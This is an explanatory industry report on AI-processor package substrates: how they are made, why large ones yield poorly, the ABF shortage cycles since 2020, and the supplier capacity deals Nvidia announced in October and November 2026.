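# Nvidia's November 2026 substrate agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics

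## What a package substrate is and how it is made

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, announced two agreements about package substrates, the small boards its processors sit on. Kinsus Interconnect Technology of Taiwan will expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea has amended the supply agreement with Nvidia that it announced in October.

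A package substrate is a small multilayer board that carries a chip, connects it to the circuit board below and brings it power. In a desktop computer's processor, it is the square of green plastic around the metal lid. A substrate is cheap compared with the silicon it carries, but a processor cannot go into a server without one, and few factories can make the large substrates that AI processors need.

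### From the chip down to the circuit board

A current AI processor consists of several pieces of silicon, called dies. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes one that the firm took out of a server, with two processor dies and eight stacks of memory in a single package. Each processor die is close to the reticle limit, the largest area that a chip-printing machine can expose at once, about 26 by 33 millimetres. To make a larger processor, manufacturers have to place dies side by side and link them with very fast connections.

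Those connections run through the interposer, a thin piece with very fine wiring that joins processor and memory and sits on the substrate. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) describes the basic interposer as an extra layer of silicon. It costs much more than an organic (resin-based) substrate because a chip foundry has to make it. Blackwell uses an organic interposer containing small silicon bridges, which link the two processor dies at 10 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*.

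TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, joins the dies and interposer in a process called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), which is a type of advanced packaging. Substrates are made in a separate step on different equipment, and either step can be short of capacity while the other has some to spare.

The substrate is the next layer in the stack. Most large processors use a package type called flip-chip ball grid array (FC-BGA). "Flip-chip" means that the silicon lies face down on tiny solder bumps, whereas older packages used wires running from the chip's edges. The ball grid array is the grid of larger solder balls that attach the underside of the substrate to the circuit board.

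The substrate connects the chip's closely spaced bumps to the more widely spaced solder balls on the circuit board. Samsung Electro-Mechanics' *High-Density Package Substrates for High-Integration Semiconductors* lists a bump spacing of 90 micrometres (0.09 millimetres) in volume production, which allows more than 12,000 contacts per square centimetre. Solder balls sit roughly a millimetre apart, so only about 100 fit in the same area. The substrate bridges this difference partly by connecting the many bumps that carry only power or ground to shared, wide sheets of copper. It leads the signal wires outward, a few rows of bumps on each layer, until they have room to go down. A chip with more contacts therefore needs a substrate with more layers, more area, or both.

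Supplying power is the harder part of the substrate's job. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) puts the power draw of Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, at up to 2,300 watts, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 for Blackwell. Regulators on the circuit board lower the voltage to about one volt before the power enters the package. Power is voltage times current, so if all of it arrived at one volt, the substrate would carry about 2,300 amperes, more than a hundred household circuits combined. At that current, a resistance of 10 millionths of an ohm would waste about 53 watts and lower the voltage by more than two per cent.

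Thick copper and a short path reduce the loss of voltage, and the shortest path is straight up. In one Intel package design described by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, silicon bridges inside the substrate block that path, so the current has to spread sideways around them. Intel calculates that running conductors vertically through the bridges cuts the voltage loss by 68 to 80 per cent.

The voltage must also stay steady. When large parts of a processor start work together, the current jumps within nanoseconds, faster than a regulator a few centimetres away can respond. Until it does, current comes from multilayer ceramic capacitors (MLCCs), tiny blocks of alternating ceramic and metal layers that each store a little charge. An MLCC releases charge into the chip when the voltage sags and refills when it recovers. Each holds very little, so designers use many, and they put them as close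 to the processor as possible because every extra millimetre of wire slows the flow. Samsung Electro-Mechanics makes both MLCCs and substrates, and Nam (2026), in *Samsung Electro-Mechanics expands substrate, MLCC supply to Nvidia*, reports that the company's expanded partnership with Nvidia covers both.

A substrate has to be stiff and flat, and it has to stay that way through every heating and cooling in its life. The packaging company sets thousands of bumps down on the substrate at once, and if a corner lifts by a fraction of a bump's height, some of them won't connect. Samsung Electro-Mechanics also lists shielding the chip from outside stress as one of a substrate's functions.

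### How a factory makes one

Manufacturers build a substrate outwards from its core, a sheet of resin stiffened with woven glass and covered with copper on both faces. Samsung Electro-Mechanics lists standard cores from 0.4 to 1.2 millimetres thick. The best glass for the core is T-glass, a low-expansion type that TrendForce (2025) calls indispensable and that has been scarce. Factories make many substrates together on large panels and cut them apart near the end.

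The factory first drills holes through the core and lines them with copper in a plating bath to connect the two faces. Gotro (2018) distinguishes these mechanically drilled through-holes from microvias, the much smaller holes that a laser cuts in the layers above. The factory then etches a first pattern of wiring into the copper on each face. At this stage, the product is similar to an ordinary circuit board.

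The fine work begins with Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), which insulates the copper layers of high-end substrates from one another. Ajinomoto, the Japanese food company that sells the seasoning monosodium glutamate, invented it. The film is made of resin with a mineral filler. According to the Polymer Innovation Blog, the filler is a trade secret, probably a form of silica, and the resin comes 10 to 100 micrometres thick between a plastic carrier and a protective cover sheet. ABF has no woven glass in it, so it is weaker than the core, but it is also smooth and even, which allows a laser to cut very small holes in it.

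Altium's *Newer PCB Materials* describes the lamination. Workers prepare the surface of the core and dry it at 130 °C for half an hour. A machine cuts the film, peels off the cover sheet and lays the film in place. A vacuum press removes the air and pushes the soft resin down between the copper wires, and a hot metal plate levels the top. The carrier then comes off, and the resin hardens for another half hour at 170 to 190 °C. The Asia Business Daily's *Visiting the 'Bul-ti' Samsung Electro-Mechanics FC-BGA Factory*, a reporter's account of a working plant, gives the temperature of this last step as 183 °C.

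Insulation now covers the panel's wiring. A laser drills holes called microvias through the insulation to the copper below. Drilling leaves a smear of melted resin at the bottom of each hole, which a chemical bath called desmear removes. If any smear remains, the next layer of copper makes poor contact there, and the fault may not show until the substrate heats up in use.

The factory adds the wiring by a semi-additive process. According to PCB007 Magazine, this starts with a chemical bath that deposits a very thin seed layer of copper over the bare film and into the holes. Next the factory covers the seed layer with a light-sensitive film, exposes it to light in the pattern of the wiring, and washes the film away wherever a wire should go. Electroplating builds up copper in those channels and fills the microvias. The factory then strips off the rest of the light-sensitive film and briefly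 etches away the seed layer between the wires.

An ordinary circuit board starts with a full sheet of copper, and acid removes what the design does not need. The acid eats sideways as well as down, so thin wires in thick copper come out ragged or vanish. Substrate makers avoid this with the semi-additive process, in which the acid has to remove only the thin seed layer and the wires keep their shape.

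One build-up pass consists of the film, laser, desmear, seed, plating and etch steps. Each pass adds a layer to both sides of the core, because building up one side more than the other would make the board curl. Each layer is built on the one before, so the passes must run in sequence, with the panel returning to the start of the line for each new pass. On a core with two copper layers, six passes produce a 14-layer substrate and ten produce a 22-layer one.

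After the last pass, the factory coats both faces with solder mask, a protective varnish with openings for the contacts, and finishes the exposed copper so that solder will stick to it. It then adds the bumps, cuts the panel into pieces and tests each piece electrically for broken wires and for wires that touch. Cameras check the surface, and other instruments measure the flatness. Many factories also inspect between passes because, as Onto Innovation's *Addressing the ABF Substrate Shortage with In Line Monitoring* explains, a flaw in any single layer can ruin the finished piece. (Onto sells the inspection machines, but the point does not depend on that.) A broken wire in the third layer cannot be reached once the fourth covers it, so every later pass on that piece is wasted.

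### Why large substrates are hard to make

Server substrates have over four times the area of those in personal computers and more than twice as many layers, or over 20, according to Hwang, a Samsung Electro-Mechanics executive cited in The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics "Expanding High-Value FCBGA Share to Over 50% Within 2 Years"*. Hwang added that the combination of large size and many layers makes it hard for newcomers to achieve good yield and reliability. The physics supports this, although an established maker also has reason to emphasize the obstacles its rivals face.

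*Floorplet* (2023), a paper on how to arrange dies in a package, defines warpage as bending caused by mismatched thermal expansion, and lists cracked dies and substrates among the effects of warpage. The bending begins when the packaging company attaches the silicon. According to the IEEE Electronics Packaging Society, the solder melts at about 230 °C, the package cools to room temperature, it heats up again to between 150 and 200 °C while resin fills the space around the bumps, and then it cools again.

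Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million for each degree of warming, and an organic substrate by several times as much. If the difference is 10 parts per million, cooling by 205 degrees would make an unattached substrate shrink about 80 micrometres more than the silicon across a 40-millimetre width. That is nearly the distance from one bump to the next. Because the solder has already set and holds the two together, they bend into a shallow dome.

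Warping is a bigger problem in larger substrates because, for a given curvature, the height difference between the centre and the edge grows with the square of the width. An 85-millimetre substrate bends out of flat by nearly three times as much as a 50-millimetre one with the same curvature, but the bumps it has to meet are no taller.

One defence is a thicker core. According to its product list, Samsung Electro-Mechanics mass-produces substrates of up to six layers with a core of 0.15 millimetres, up to 12 with 0.4 millimetres, and up to 20 with 0.8 millimetres or more. However, current and signals have to travel further through a thicker core. Another defence is to brace the package from above. Chu and colleagues note that Rubin has a stiffener in addition to the metal lid, while Blackwell had only the lid.

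These defences may already have fallen short in Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia had planned as a four-die processor. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* relays a report that the package bent in several directions, so that the dies lost proper contact with the substrate. TrendForce says Nvidia switched to two dies because of yield and cost. Both accounts come from one Taiwanese newspaper, the Commercial Times, so they amount to a single unconfirmed report.

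The wiring is hard to make because the lines are so fine and the layers have to line up. Samsung Electro-Mechanics lists lines 9 micrometres wide with gaps of 12, several times finer than a human hair. A speck of dust too small to harm an ordinary circuit board can join two such lines or cut one. If a 510-millimetre panel shrinks by one part in ten thousand as the resin hardens, its opposite edges move about 50 micrometres closer together, more than twice the combined width of a line and its gap. The factory has to measure each panel's distortion and rescale the next pattern to fit, or the microvias will miss their targets.

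Signals also weaken as they travel through a substrate. Chu and colleagues explain this loss for the circuit boards in Nvidia's servers, and the same physics applies inside a substrate. Fast signals travel mostly in the outer skin of a copper wire, so they lose energy if the surface is rough. The insulation around the wire absorbs part of the signal and turns it into heat. Every microvia and change of layer reflects a little of the signal back. Signals in wires that run too close together interfere with each other.

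Some of these requirements conflict. Copper bonds better to resin when the surface is rough, but a rough surface degrades high-speed signals. More layers give the wires room but also add microvias. Manufacturers have to balance these tradeoffs by adjusting the chemistry of the baths and the settings of the presses, and much of the established companies' expertise is in knowing how to do this.

Evertiq's *Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics co-invest in ABF substrate capacity* (2026) reports that makers increasingly place MLCCs and silicon capacitors inside the substrate, because chips need power with less electrical noise at high speed and the inside of the board is closer to the chip than any place on its surface. Before the first ordinary pass, a factory typically cuts cavities in the core, sets the capacitors in them, seals them with resin and drills down to their terminals with a laser.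 A sealed capacitor can't be replaced, so a bad one worth a fraction of a cent may ruin a whole substrate.

### What "capacity" measures

The number of substrates a factory can make per month depends on which substrate it is making, so that number alone doesn't describe its capacity.

The round figures in this example are illustrative and do not describe any particular company. Ignoring the edges, a square panel 510 millimetres on a side holds 100 substrates of 50 millimetres or 36 of 85 millimetres. Suppose the small substrate takes six build-up passes, the large one takes ten, and 97 per cent of pieces come through each pass without a flaw. Then 83 per cent of the small substrates (0.97 to the sixth power) and 74 per cent of the large ones will be free of flaws after their final pass.

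| Illustrative example | 50 mm substrate | 85 mm substrate |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces on one panel | 100 | 36 |
| Build-up passes | 6 | 10 |
| Good pieces from one panel | about 83 | about 27 |
| Good pieces per panel and pass | about 14 | about 2.7 |

The last row matters most to a factory with a fixed number of presses, lasers and plating baths. Each pass takes up line time, and a panel of large substrates needs more passes and yields fewer pieces. The factory therefore makes about a fifth as many large substrates as small ones per hour of line time.

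This comparison still favours the large substrate, because it assumes a yield per pass of 97 per cent for both. If flaws fall at random over the panel, a piece with nearly three times the area has nearly three times as many. Its yield per pass then drops to about 92 per cent, which leaves some 15 good pieces on the panel instead of 27, and the output per hour is closer to a tenth than a fifth. In practice flaws cluster and factories improve with experience, so the actual figures for any given product could be higher or lower. The example does show that a factory can run at full capacity and still ship far fewer pieces than it did the year before.

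The price of a substrate also depends on its area, pin count and number of layers, none of which a piece count includes. *Cost-Aware Exploration for Chiplet-Based Architecture with Advanced Packaging Technologies* (2022) fits package costs to the formula C = μ₀A + μ₁N + μ₂, where A is the substrate's area, N is its number of pins, and the three coefficients depend on the number of core and build-up layers. This linear formula fits the data well for the two configurations the paper plots, which have five and nine build-up layers.

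A manufacturer must also be able to make a given substrate before its capacity matters. In The Asia Business Daily's *Ultrafine substrate with hair thickness 1/40th competitiveness*, Shim Gyu-hyun, an executive at Samsung Electro-Mechanics, said of a new plant that the first question was whether the company could make the product at all, and that how much it could make came second. A line built for laptop substrates may have spare presses and lasers but still be unable to make the ones Nvidia needs.

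Published descriptions of current Nvidia processors give much less detail about the substrate than about the silicon. When Nvidia first showed Rubin, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip for the first time* reported that the metal lid was about as big as Blackwell's and hid the exact dimensions. Samsung Electro-Mechanics says high-performance computing requires substrates of around 110 by 110 millimetres with 26 layers. Those figures describe the top of the market and may not match Rubin's substrate.

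The abandoned version of Rubin Ultra is a second clue. TrendForce put its size at 7.5 to 8 times the reticle limit, which as a square would measure 80 to 83 millimetres on a side. A substrate has to be wider than what it carries, so the 85-millimetre substrate in the example is a plausible size for this end of the market and may well be on the small side. On the same assumptions, a panel holds only 16 substrates measuring 110 millimetres on a side. Building 26 layers on a two-layer core takes 12 passes, after which about 11 of the 16 are good. The output per hour of line time is a fifteenth of that for the small substrate.

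The expansion of "more than 3.5 times" that Kinsus promised could refer to panels, area, line time or pieces of some reference size, and these measures stop rising in proportion when the product changes. In an extreme case, a factory with 3.5 times the line time that also switched from the 50-millimetre substrate to the 85-millimetre one would ship about a third fewer pieces than before. Nvidia's processors already sit on large substrates, so the real change should be much smaller. But if the packages keep growing, the number of processors Kinsus can supply substrates for will rise by less than its capacity.

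### Who makes them

Seven companies make most high-end substrates. Ibiden and Shinko are Japanese, AT&S is Austrian, and Samsung Electro-Mechanics is the main Korean maker. *AMD opens EFB front beyond CoWoS, putting Taiwan substrate trio in play* (Wang, 2026) lists Unimicron, Kinsus and Nan Ya PCB as the three leading suppliers in Taiwan. Nvidia's substrate suppliers are much smaller than Nvidia. *Ibiden expands AI packaging substrate capacity for Intel from 2029* (Chiang, 2026) reports that Ibiden expects revenue of 565 billion yen, about 3.6 billion dollars, in its 2026 financial year. Japanese companies dominated the business in the early 2000s, helped by being close to Ajinomoto. According to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news service, Taiwan has since overtaken them in market share, after its manufacturers returned from China during the US-China trade war and invested heavily in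 new lines.

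## From the shortage of 2020 to full order books in mid-2026

Intel introduced ABF substrates in the late 1990s, and their makers have been through repeated booms and slumps since. *Shares of this obscure chip component supplier have surged by over 1200%* (Wu and Mochizuki, 2021) describes the early ones. Sales rose with the internet boom of the early 2000s, then fell late in the decade as smartphones began to replace PCs, and substrate makers lost money. Demand recovered around 2018, when 5G network equipment makers began using ABF substrates in routers and base stations.

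The makers added little capacity in response. *The substrate crisis deepens*, from the chip industry's trade association, SEMI, attributes this to fear that demand would fall again and leave lines idle. Customers had also pushed prices so low for so long that the makers had little money to invest.

### The shortage of 2020 to 2022

When the pandemic began, the substrate industry had almost no spare capacity. People working and studying at home bought laptops and tablets, and cloud companies bought servers, while the 5G build-out continued. In July 2020 a fire disrupted production at Nittobo, the Japanese company that makes glass cloth for substrate cores, and in October another damaged a Unimicron substrate plant in Taiwan. By the end of the year buyers were waiting four to five months and paying up to 40 per cent more, according to Fusion Worldwide's *ABF substrate shortages project further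 constraints into 2021* (2020). Fusion is a parts distributor and gains when customers hurry to buy, but its estimate of the wait is close to SEMI's figure of 14 weeks or more.

More money could not have ended the shortage quickly. DIGITIMES reported in May 2021 that substrate makers were waiting 12 to 18 months for key machines. In July it reported that yields on new lines usually started at 30 to 50 per cent and rose slowly. Experienced makers also had trouble with yields. 3D InCites' *IFTLE 479 ABF substrate shortages consolidation continues* (2021) cites yields of 70 per cent or lower for the high-end products of Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus.

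The ABF substrates in short supply were cheap parts. Wu and Mochizuki put the price at 50 cents for a simple chip and over 20 dollars for a premium server processor. Because of the shortage, Broadcom told customers that its main router chip would take 70 weeks to arrive instead of 63, and Intel warned that its PC processor revenue would fall. Makers of car chips fared worse because they buy too few substrates to get priority.

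The imbalance behind the shortage was fairly small. In July 2021 Citigroup's analysts expected supply to grow by 16 per cent a year through 2024 and demand by 18 to 19 per cent, which meant demand would outgrow supply by only 5 to 8 per cent over three years. But customers and makers cannot quickly replace the missing few per cent, so buyers bid up the price of everything available. A surplus of a few per cent likewise pushes prices down.

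Substrate makers did very well in this period. Nan Ya PCB's profit rose tenfold in 2020 to a 12-year high, according to 魏, a reporter for the Taiwanese financial site cnyes. Its share price rose thirteenfold in the three years to September 2021. Kang reports in *Taiwan ABF substrate suppliers to post record 2022 revenues* that the company's 2022 revenue was its highest ever.

### Chip companies help to pay for new lines

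Intel was the first to act, and by May 2021 it had agreements under which Ibiden and AT&S would build lines to fill only Intel's orders. By July, DIGITIMES reported, Intel had booked dedicated capacity at Unimicron, Ibiden, Shinko and AT&S for the next five years and was setting up a joint plant with Unimicron at Yangmei in northern Taiwan.

AMD, Intel's main rival in processors, followed in April 2021, when its chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that "there has been under-investment in the industry" and that the company would invest in substrate lines dedicated to AMD. DIGITIMES reported that AMD was negotiating with Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus to pay part of the cost of such lines. All three suppliers declined to comment.

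Reports about Nvidia from that time are vaguer. DIGITIMES's sources thought Nvidia might copy AMD. Tom's Hardware's *Microchip Substrate Shortage Is Expected To End by 2022* mentions that Nvidia was offering higher prices to get more supply, but does not name a supplier.

With this backing, the makers expanded fast. Kinsus planned to increase capacity by 30 to 40 per cent a year from 2021 to 2023, which would bring it to between 2.2 and 2.7 times its starting level. AT&S chose a new site in Kulim, Malaysia. Business Today's *AT&S to start operations in Kulim by 2024* (2021) puts the cost of the first phase at 1.7 billion euros and dates the groundbreaking to 30 October 2021.

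The industry seemed to expect demand to stay strong. Unimicron said in July 2021 that it had allocated most of its ABF capacity through 2025. That December its chairman, Tzyy-Jang Tseng, predicted that supply would stay at least 20 per cent short of demand throughout 2022 (Liu and Ke, *ABF substrate supply to see 20% shortage throughout 2022, says Unimicron*).

### The slump of 2022 to 2024

The shortage was over within nine months. On 1 September 2022 DIGITIMES reported a slight oversupply, which its sources blamed mainly on weak demand for PC processors and graphics chips. Revenue at all three Taiwanese makers had nonetheless risen again in August, probably because they were still delivering on older orders.

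Customers had meanwhile built up stocks, which they now used before buying more. In July 2023 Counterpoint Research's *ABF Substrate Demand Likely to Recover in H2 2023* called the downturn worse than expected. The three Taiwanese makers had told investors that capacity utilization at their factories, which had already fallen, would fall further that spring. DIGITIMES expected the market for all chip substrates to shrink by about 30 per cent in 2023.

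DIGITIMES also cited industry sources who put the ABF oversupply in 2023 at only 5 per cent. That sounds harmless, but Nan Ya PCB's accounts, which Quartr's *Nan Ya Printed Circuit Board (8046) Q4 2024 earnings summary* (2025) sets out, show how much damage a slump of this kind can do:

| Nan Ya PCB, millions of Taiwan dollars | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about 42,300 | 32,283 |
| Gross margin | 19% | 1% |
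| Operating profit or loss | 6,330 | −1,267 |
| Net profit | 5,817 | 204 |
| Cash from operations | 16,513 | 2,160 |

Revenue had already fallen by 34.6 per cent in 2023, so by 2024 the company was selling half as much as in its record year. The table also shows why substrate makers fear an idle line. Between 2023 and 2024 revenue fell by about 10 billion Taiwan dollars and operating profit by 7.6 billion, so each dollar of lost sales reduced profit by roughly three-quarters of a dollar. When the company makes less, it saves on film, copper and chemicals but still has to pay for the building and machines.

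AI demand for substrates was too small for even very fast growth to make up for a bad year in PCs. Nvidia's A100 and H100 processors used large substrates with many layers, but Counterpoint Research estimated in 2023 that all data-centre graphics processors together accounted for a low single-digit percentage of ABF demand.

The slump led AT&S to scale back its Kulim plant during construction. The company had designed the site with two factory buildings, but in 2023 it went ahead with the first and decided to finish only the outer shell of the second. AT&S said that equipping the second would depend on the market and on "the situation of a relevant customer", which it did not name. It cut planned investment by 450 million euros over two years. It also said it was in talks with a major customer to adjust the capacity and the customer's contribution to the financing. By early 2024 the second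 building was "wind and water tight", in the company's words as published by I-Connect007, but had no production.

AT&S's revenue fell 13 per cent that financial year, to 1.55 billion euros. DIGITIMES reports that earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) fell from 417 million euros to 307 million, and that the company proposed paying no dividend. AT&S also planned to cut up to 1,000 jobs to cope with falling prices, according to I-Connect007.

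A customer's promise to help with the cost had therefore not protected AT&S very well. When demand fell, the two companies reopened the terms, and AT&S was left with a building that earned nothing. A supplier with that experience would probably want firmer commitments before building again, and the agreements AT&S announced in 2026 are consistent with that. Taiwan's makers were cautious too, and Wang reports that they restarted their expansions only when they could see orders two to three years ahead.

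### Scarcity returns in 2025 and 2026

In September 2023 DIGITIMES's sources predicted that ABF substrates would be 5 to 8 per cent short in 2024 and 2025. They were too early, as Nan Ya PCB's operating loss in 2024 shows. The recovery became clear in spring 2025, when DIGITIMES reported that AI servers had brought Taiwan's three makers back to double-digit growth. DIGITIMES's *AI客戶不只搶料、更要搶產能 ABF載板缺口看至2028* (2026) dates the start of the shortage to the first half of 2026. Wang's *AI chip rivalry escalates* reports that Unimicron, Kinsus and Nan Ya PCB had sold out by April.

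Makers produced 7.72 billion dollars' worth of ABF substrates in 2025, 18.6 per cent more than the year before, according to figures from the Taiwan Printed Circuit Association and the research institute ITRI, published by I-Connect007. For all chip substrates, including the simpler kind used in phones and memory, the two bodies expect growth of 32.3 per cent in 2026, to 19.51 billion dollars.

Graphics processors for AI, mostly Nvidia's, are the best-known source of the demand. The association also lists the custom chips (ASICs) that cloud companies design for themselves and the chips in the high-speed network switches that connect AI servers. Server CPUs, which are general-purpose processors, add to the demand. AT&S (2026) attributes part of their growth to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own and need a lot of general-purpose computing.

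According to the forecast in the same I-Connect007 article, 14 million servers will ship in 2026, up 11.6 per cent, including 3.7 million AI servers, up 55.9 per cent. Those figures imply that AI servers account for about nine-tenths of the increase and that shipments of other servers are nearly flat.

Each AI chip also needs far more substrate. Counterpoint Research's *From T Glass Crisis Capacity Erosion The Multi Year Substrate Shortage* estimates that an advanced AI chip takes about ten times as much ABF as a PC chip. According to a Goldman Sachs forecast summarized in Wallstreetcn's *From Storage, MLCC, ABF to Indium Phosphide* (2026), the usual AI substrate measures 75 by 85 millimetres and has 14 or 16 layers, but will grow to 120 by 150 millimetres and more than 20 layers in 2027. The larger substrate has 2.8 times the area, needs more build-up passes and has a lower yield.

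Prices have risen unevenly. Counterpoint Research expected increases of 3 to 5 per cent a quarter in the first half of 2026. Wccftech's *MSG Maker, Ajinomoto, To Raise Prices By 30%* cites a Commercial Times report of increases of 5 to 10 per cent from the second half of the year, and of over 30 per cent in the spot market, where buyers without contracts buy. Goldman Sachs forecast a rise of 30 to 35 per cent for 2026. Five per cent a quarter compounds to only about 22 per cent a year, so Goldman Sachs was either expecting much steeper increases or also counting the shift to larger, more expensive substrates.

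These increases started from a low base. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026) found that Taiwanese prices were still well below their 2022 peak, even though production and sales had risen substantially. So a maker deciding whether to build in the spring of 2026 had full factories, but prices had not yet returned to that peak.

The order books filled further over the summer. In August, Wang (2026) reported in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* that Nvidia, AMD and the large cloud companies were locking in ABF capacity through 2028 and pressing suppliers to start planning for 2029 and 2030. Deals in which the customer pays part of the investment had also returned.

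A long order book can overstate future demand. In 2021, Unimicron had allocated most of its capacity four years ahead and Intel had booked capacity for five years, but the glut arrived in 2022. Buyers who fear a shortage also order more than they need. Chen Shin-hui, an economist at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taiwan, sees some of this in the current boom. In *Global ABF substrate gap widens amid AI packaging demand*, Lin (2026) quotes Chen as saying that long waits for memory and CPUs in 2025 had led companies to buy in advance, which raised demand for substrates.

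This boom may last longer. Counterpoint Research argues that the "work from home" boom depended on consumers, whereas companies building data centres plan further ahead. Chen also considers the shortage a structural change rather than a passing disruption. Demand for PCs and phones is recovering only moderately in 2026, so the shortage does not depend on a burst of household spending that could stop as suddenly as the last one did. But it does depend on a few very large buyers, and a spending cut by two or three of them would eliminate a large share of orders.

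### How large the gap is

Published estimates agree that supply will fall short in 2027. They disagree about how much.

Lin cites industry estimates of an 8 per cent gap in 2026 and 22 per cent by 2030, but does not say who made them or how. Counterpoint Research forecasts a 20 per cent gap because completely new plants will not open before 2027. BestPCBs, a circuit-board vendor, forecasts a gap of about 10 per cent in the second half of 2026, widening to about 20 per cent in 2027.

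The highest and most recent figure comes from DIGITIMES's *關鍵材料短缺且設備交期拉長 高階ABF載板2027年缺口恐達4成* (2026), published on 2 December, two weeks after Nvidia's announcement. It puts the possible gap in 2027 at 40 per cent, for high-end ABF substrates only. DIGITIMES forecasts demand of 213,600 square metres for that year.

Taiwan's Market Intelligence & Consulting Institute (MIC) ranks ABF substrates second, after memory chips, among the shortages that will be hardest to resolve in 2027, according to 蘇 (2026) in *AI越紅供應越緊 2027半導體「缺料大魔王」點名了*. MIC thinks the pressure could continue into 2028 and then perhaps ease. Wang (2026), in *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage*, expects the shortage to last through 2028.

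| Estimate | What it covers | 2026 | 2027 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry estimates in Lin | All ABF substrates | 8% | – | 22% by 2030 |
| Counterpoint Research | All ABF substrates | – | 20% | – |
| Forecast given by BestPCBs | All ABF substrates | about 10% (second half) | about 20% | – |
| DIGITIMES | High-end ABF substrates | – | up to 40% | – |
| MIC, in 蘇 | Ranking, no percentage | – | second-hardest shortage | may ease in 2028 |
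| Goldman Sachs, in Wallstreetcn | No percentage | short | short | – |

The figures of 20 and 40 per cent may not conflict. If high-end substrates made up half the market and the other half were in balance, a 40 per cent gap at the high end would be a 20 per cent gap overall. Lin's figures and Counterpoint Research's are harder to reconcile. If Lin's figure rose steadily from 8 per cent in 2026 to 22 per cent in 2030, it would be about 12 per cent in 2027, little more than half of what Counterpoint Research expects for that year.

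The size of the gap also depends on whether the 40 per cent is a share of demand or of supply. If it is a share of demand, suppliers can make about 128,000 of DIGITIMES's 213,600 square metres and would need to raise output by two-thirds to close the gap. If it is a share of supply, they would need to raise output by only 40 per cent.

Any estimate for 2027 depends heavily on package size. If 213,600 square metres is the area of the finished pieces, it is enough for about 33 million substrates at today's 75 by 85 millimetres, but fewer than 12 million at the size Goldman Sachs expects in 2027. If Nvidia or a cloud company delays a larger package by a year, or drops it, as Nvidia is said to have done with the four-die Rubin Ultra, part of the forecast shortage disappears without any new factories.

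Forecasts of shortage also call for some caution. Tseng, for 2022, and DIGITIMES's sources, for 2024 and 2025, both predicted tighter supply than followed. Makers and their investors supply much of the information behind such forecasts, and they benefit when customers believe that capacity is running out. The shortage in 2026 is real, since factories are full and buyers are paying more. Estimates for 2028 and beyond deserve much less weight than those for 2027, because it is already too late for most new plants to add supply in 2027.

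### What other suppliers announced before October 2026

AT&S made the largest of these announcements in June 2026. The company will equip its empty second plant in Kulim, add capacity in the first, which already makes substrates for AMD, and build a new factory for substrate cores and advanced circuit boards. It estimates the total cost at 1.5 to 2.0 billion euros.

AMD is one of two customers behind the plan. AT&S did not name the other, but Schwarz-Goerlich reports in *AT&S invests up to €2 billion in Malaysia plan* that industry sources say it is Intel. AT&S described the investment as "fully supported and financed by long-term customer commitments", but said in the same June announcement that key financial terms still had to be finalized and signed.

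AT&S's forecasts suggest that much of the customers' money will come early. The company raised its planned capital spending for the 2026/27 financial year from 400 million euros to between 1.0 and 1.2 billion, but still expects positive operating free cash flow, meaning that the business will bring in more cash than it spends on plant and equipment. It expects the customers' payments to lift revenue and earnings in the same year, although the expansion will take "the next couple of years" to have its full effect on operations. It now forecasts revenue growth of 45 to 55 per cent, up from 30 to 35, and an EBITDA margin of 32 to 37 per cent, up from 25 to 29. The share price rose by more than 28 per cent on the first trading day after the news.

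AT&S does not have to spend time putting up a building, as others do, because it already has the shell it could not afford to fill with machines in 2023. It still has to obtain and install those machines, and its forecast assumes that the tight supply of glass-fibre material will not get significantly worse.

LG Innotek, a South Korean maker of electronic components, is spending more than 1 trillion won on a new substrate plant in Haiphong, Vietnam. Only part of that investment will increase the supply of substrates for AI processors. Wang (2026), in *LG Innotek's Vietnam substrate investment plan comes as FC-BGA demand broadens*, lists three products for the expansion: FC-BGA substrates, substrates for radio modules and substrates for chip-scale packages, a compact type common in phones. The split between them determines how much the plant will add to the supply that Nvidia and its competitors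 are short of, but it can't be worked out from the total investment.

Taiwan's three large makers were also expanding again by June to supply customers in graphics processors, CPUs and ASICs. (Kinsus's spending is covered with its Nvidia agreement.) Samsung Electro-Mechanics was preparing to expand its plant in Sejong, South Korea. Chiang reported that Ibiden's additional capacity for Intel will not start until 2029. Goldman Sachs expected no significant increase in industry supply before the second half of 2027, and customers had already reserved much of the supply due after that.

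## October 2026: Nvidia's plan for 2.5 times the substrate capacity

On 21 October 2026, four weeks before the Kinsus agreement, Nvidia announced that six suppliers would expand their factories to meet its orders. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, presented the plan at the company's GTC Berlin conference. Ibiden, Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Unimicron make substrates. The other three suppliers package or test chips. Amkor, an American company, does both. King Yuan Electronics (KYEC) tests chips and Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL) mainly packages them; both are Taiwanese.

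Nvidia intends to raise the substrate capacity for its products to 2.5 times the present level within three years, according to DoNews's Chinese report on the announcement, *英伟达携手六大供应链伙伴扩产* (2026). That is growth of about 36 per cent a year, roughly twice the 2025 growth rate in the value of global ABF substrate output.

### The substrate agreements

Nvidia is prepaying Ibiden billions of dollars to reserve capacity at its plant in Ono, central Japan. Ibiden aims to triple the plant's capacity, and the new lines should start ramping up in the first quarter of 2028. Even two billion dollars would be more than half the revenue Ibiden expects for its 2026 financial year. 张 writes in *英伟达与供应链伙伴扩大产能，未来三年基板产能计划提升至2.5倍* that the companies had announced the Ibiden agreement before October.

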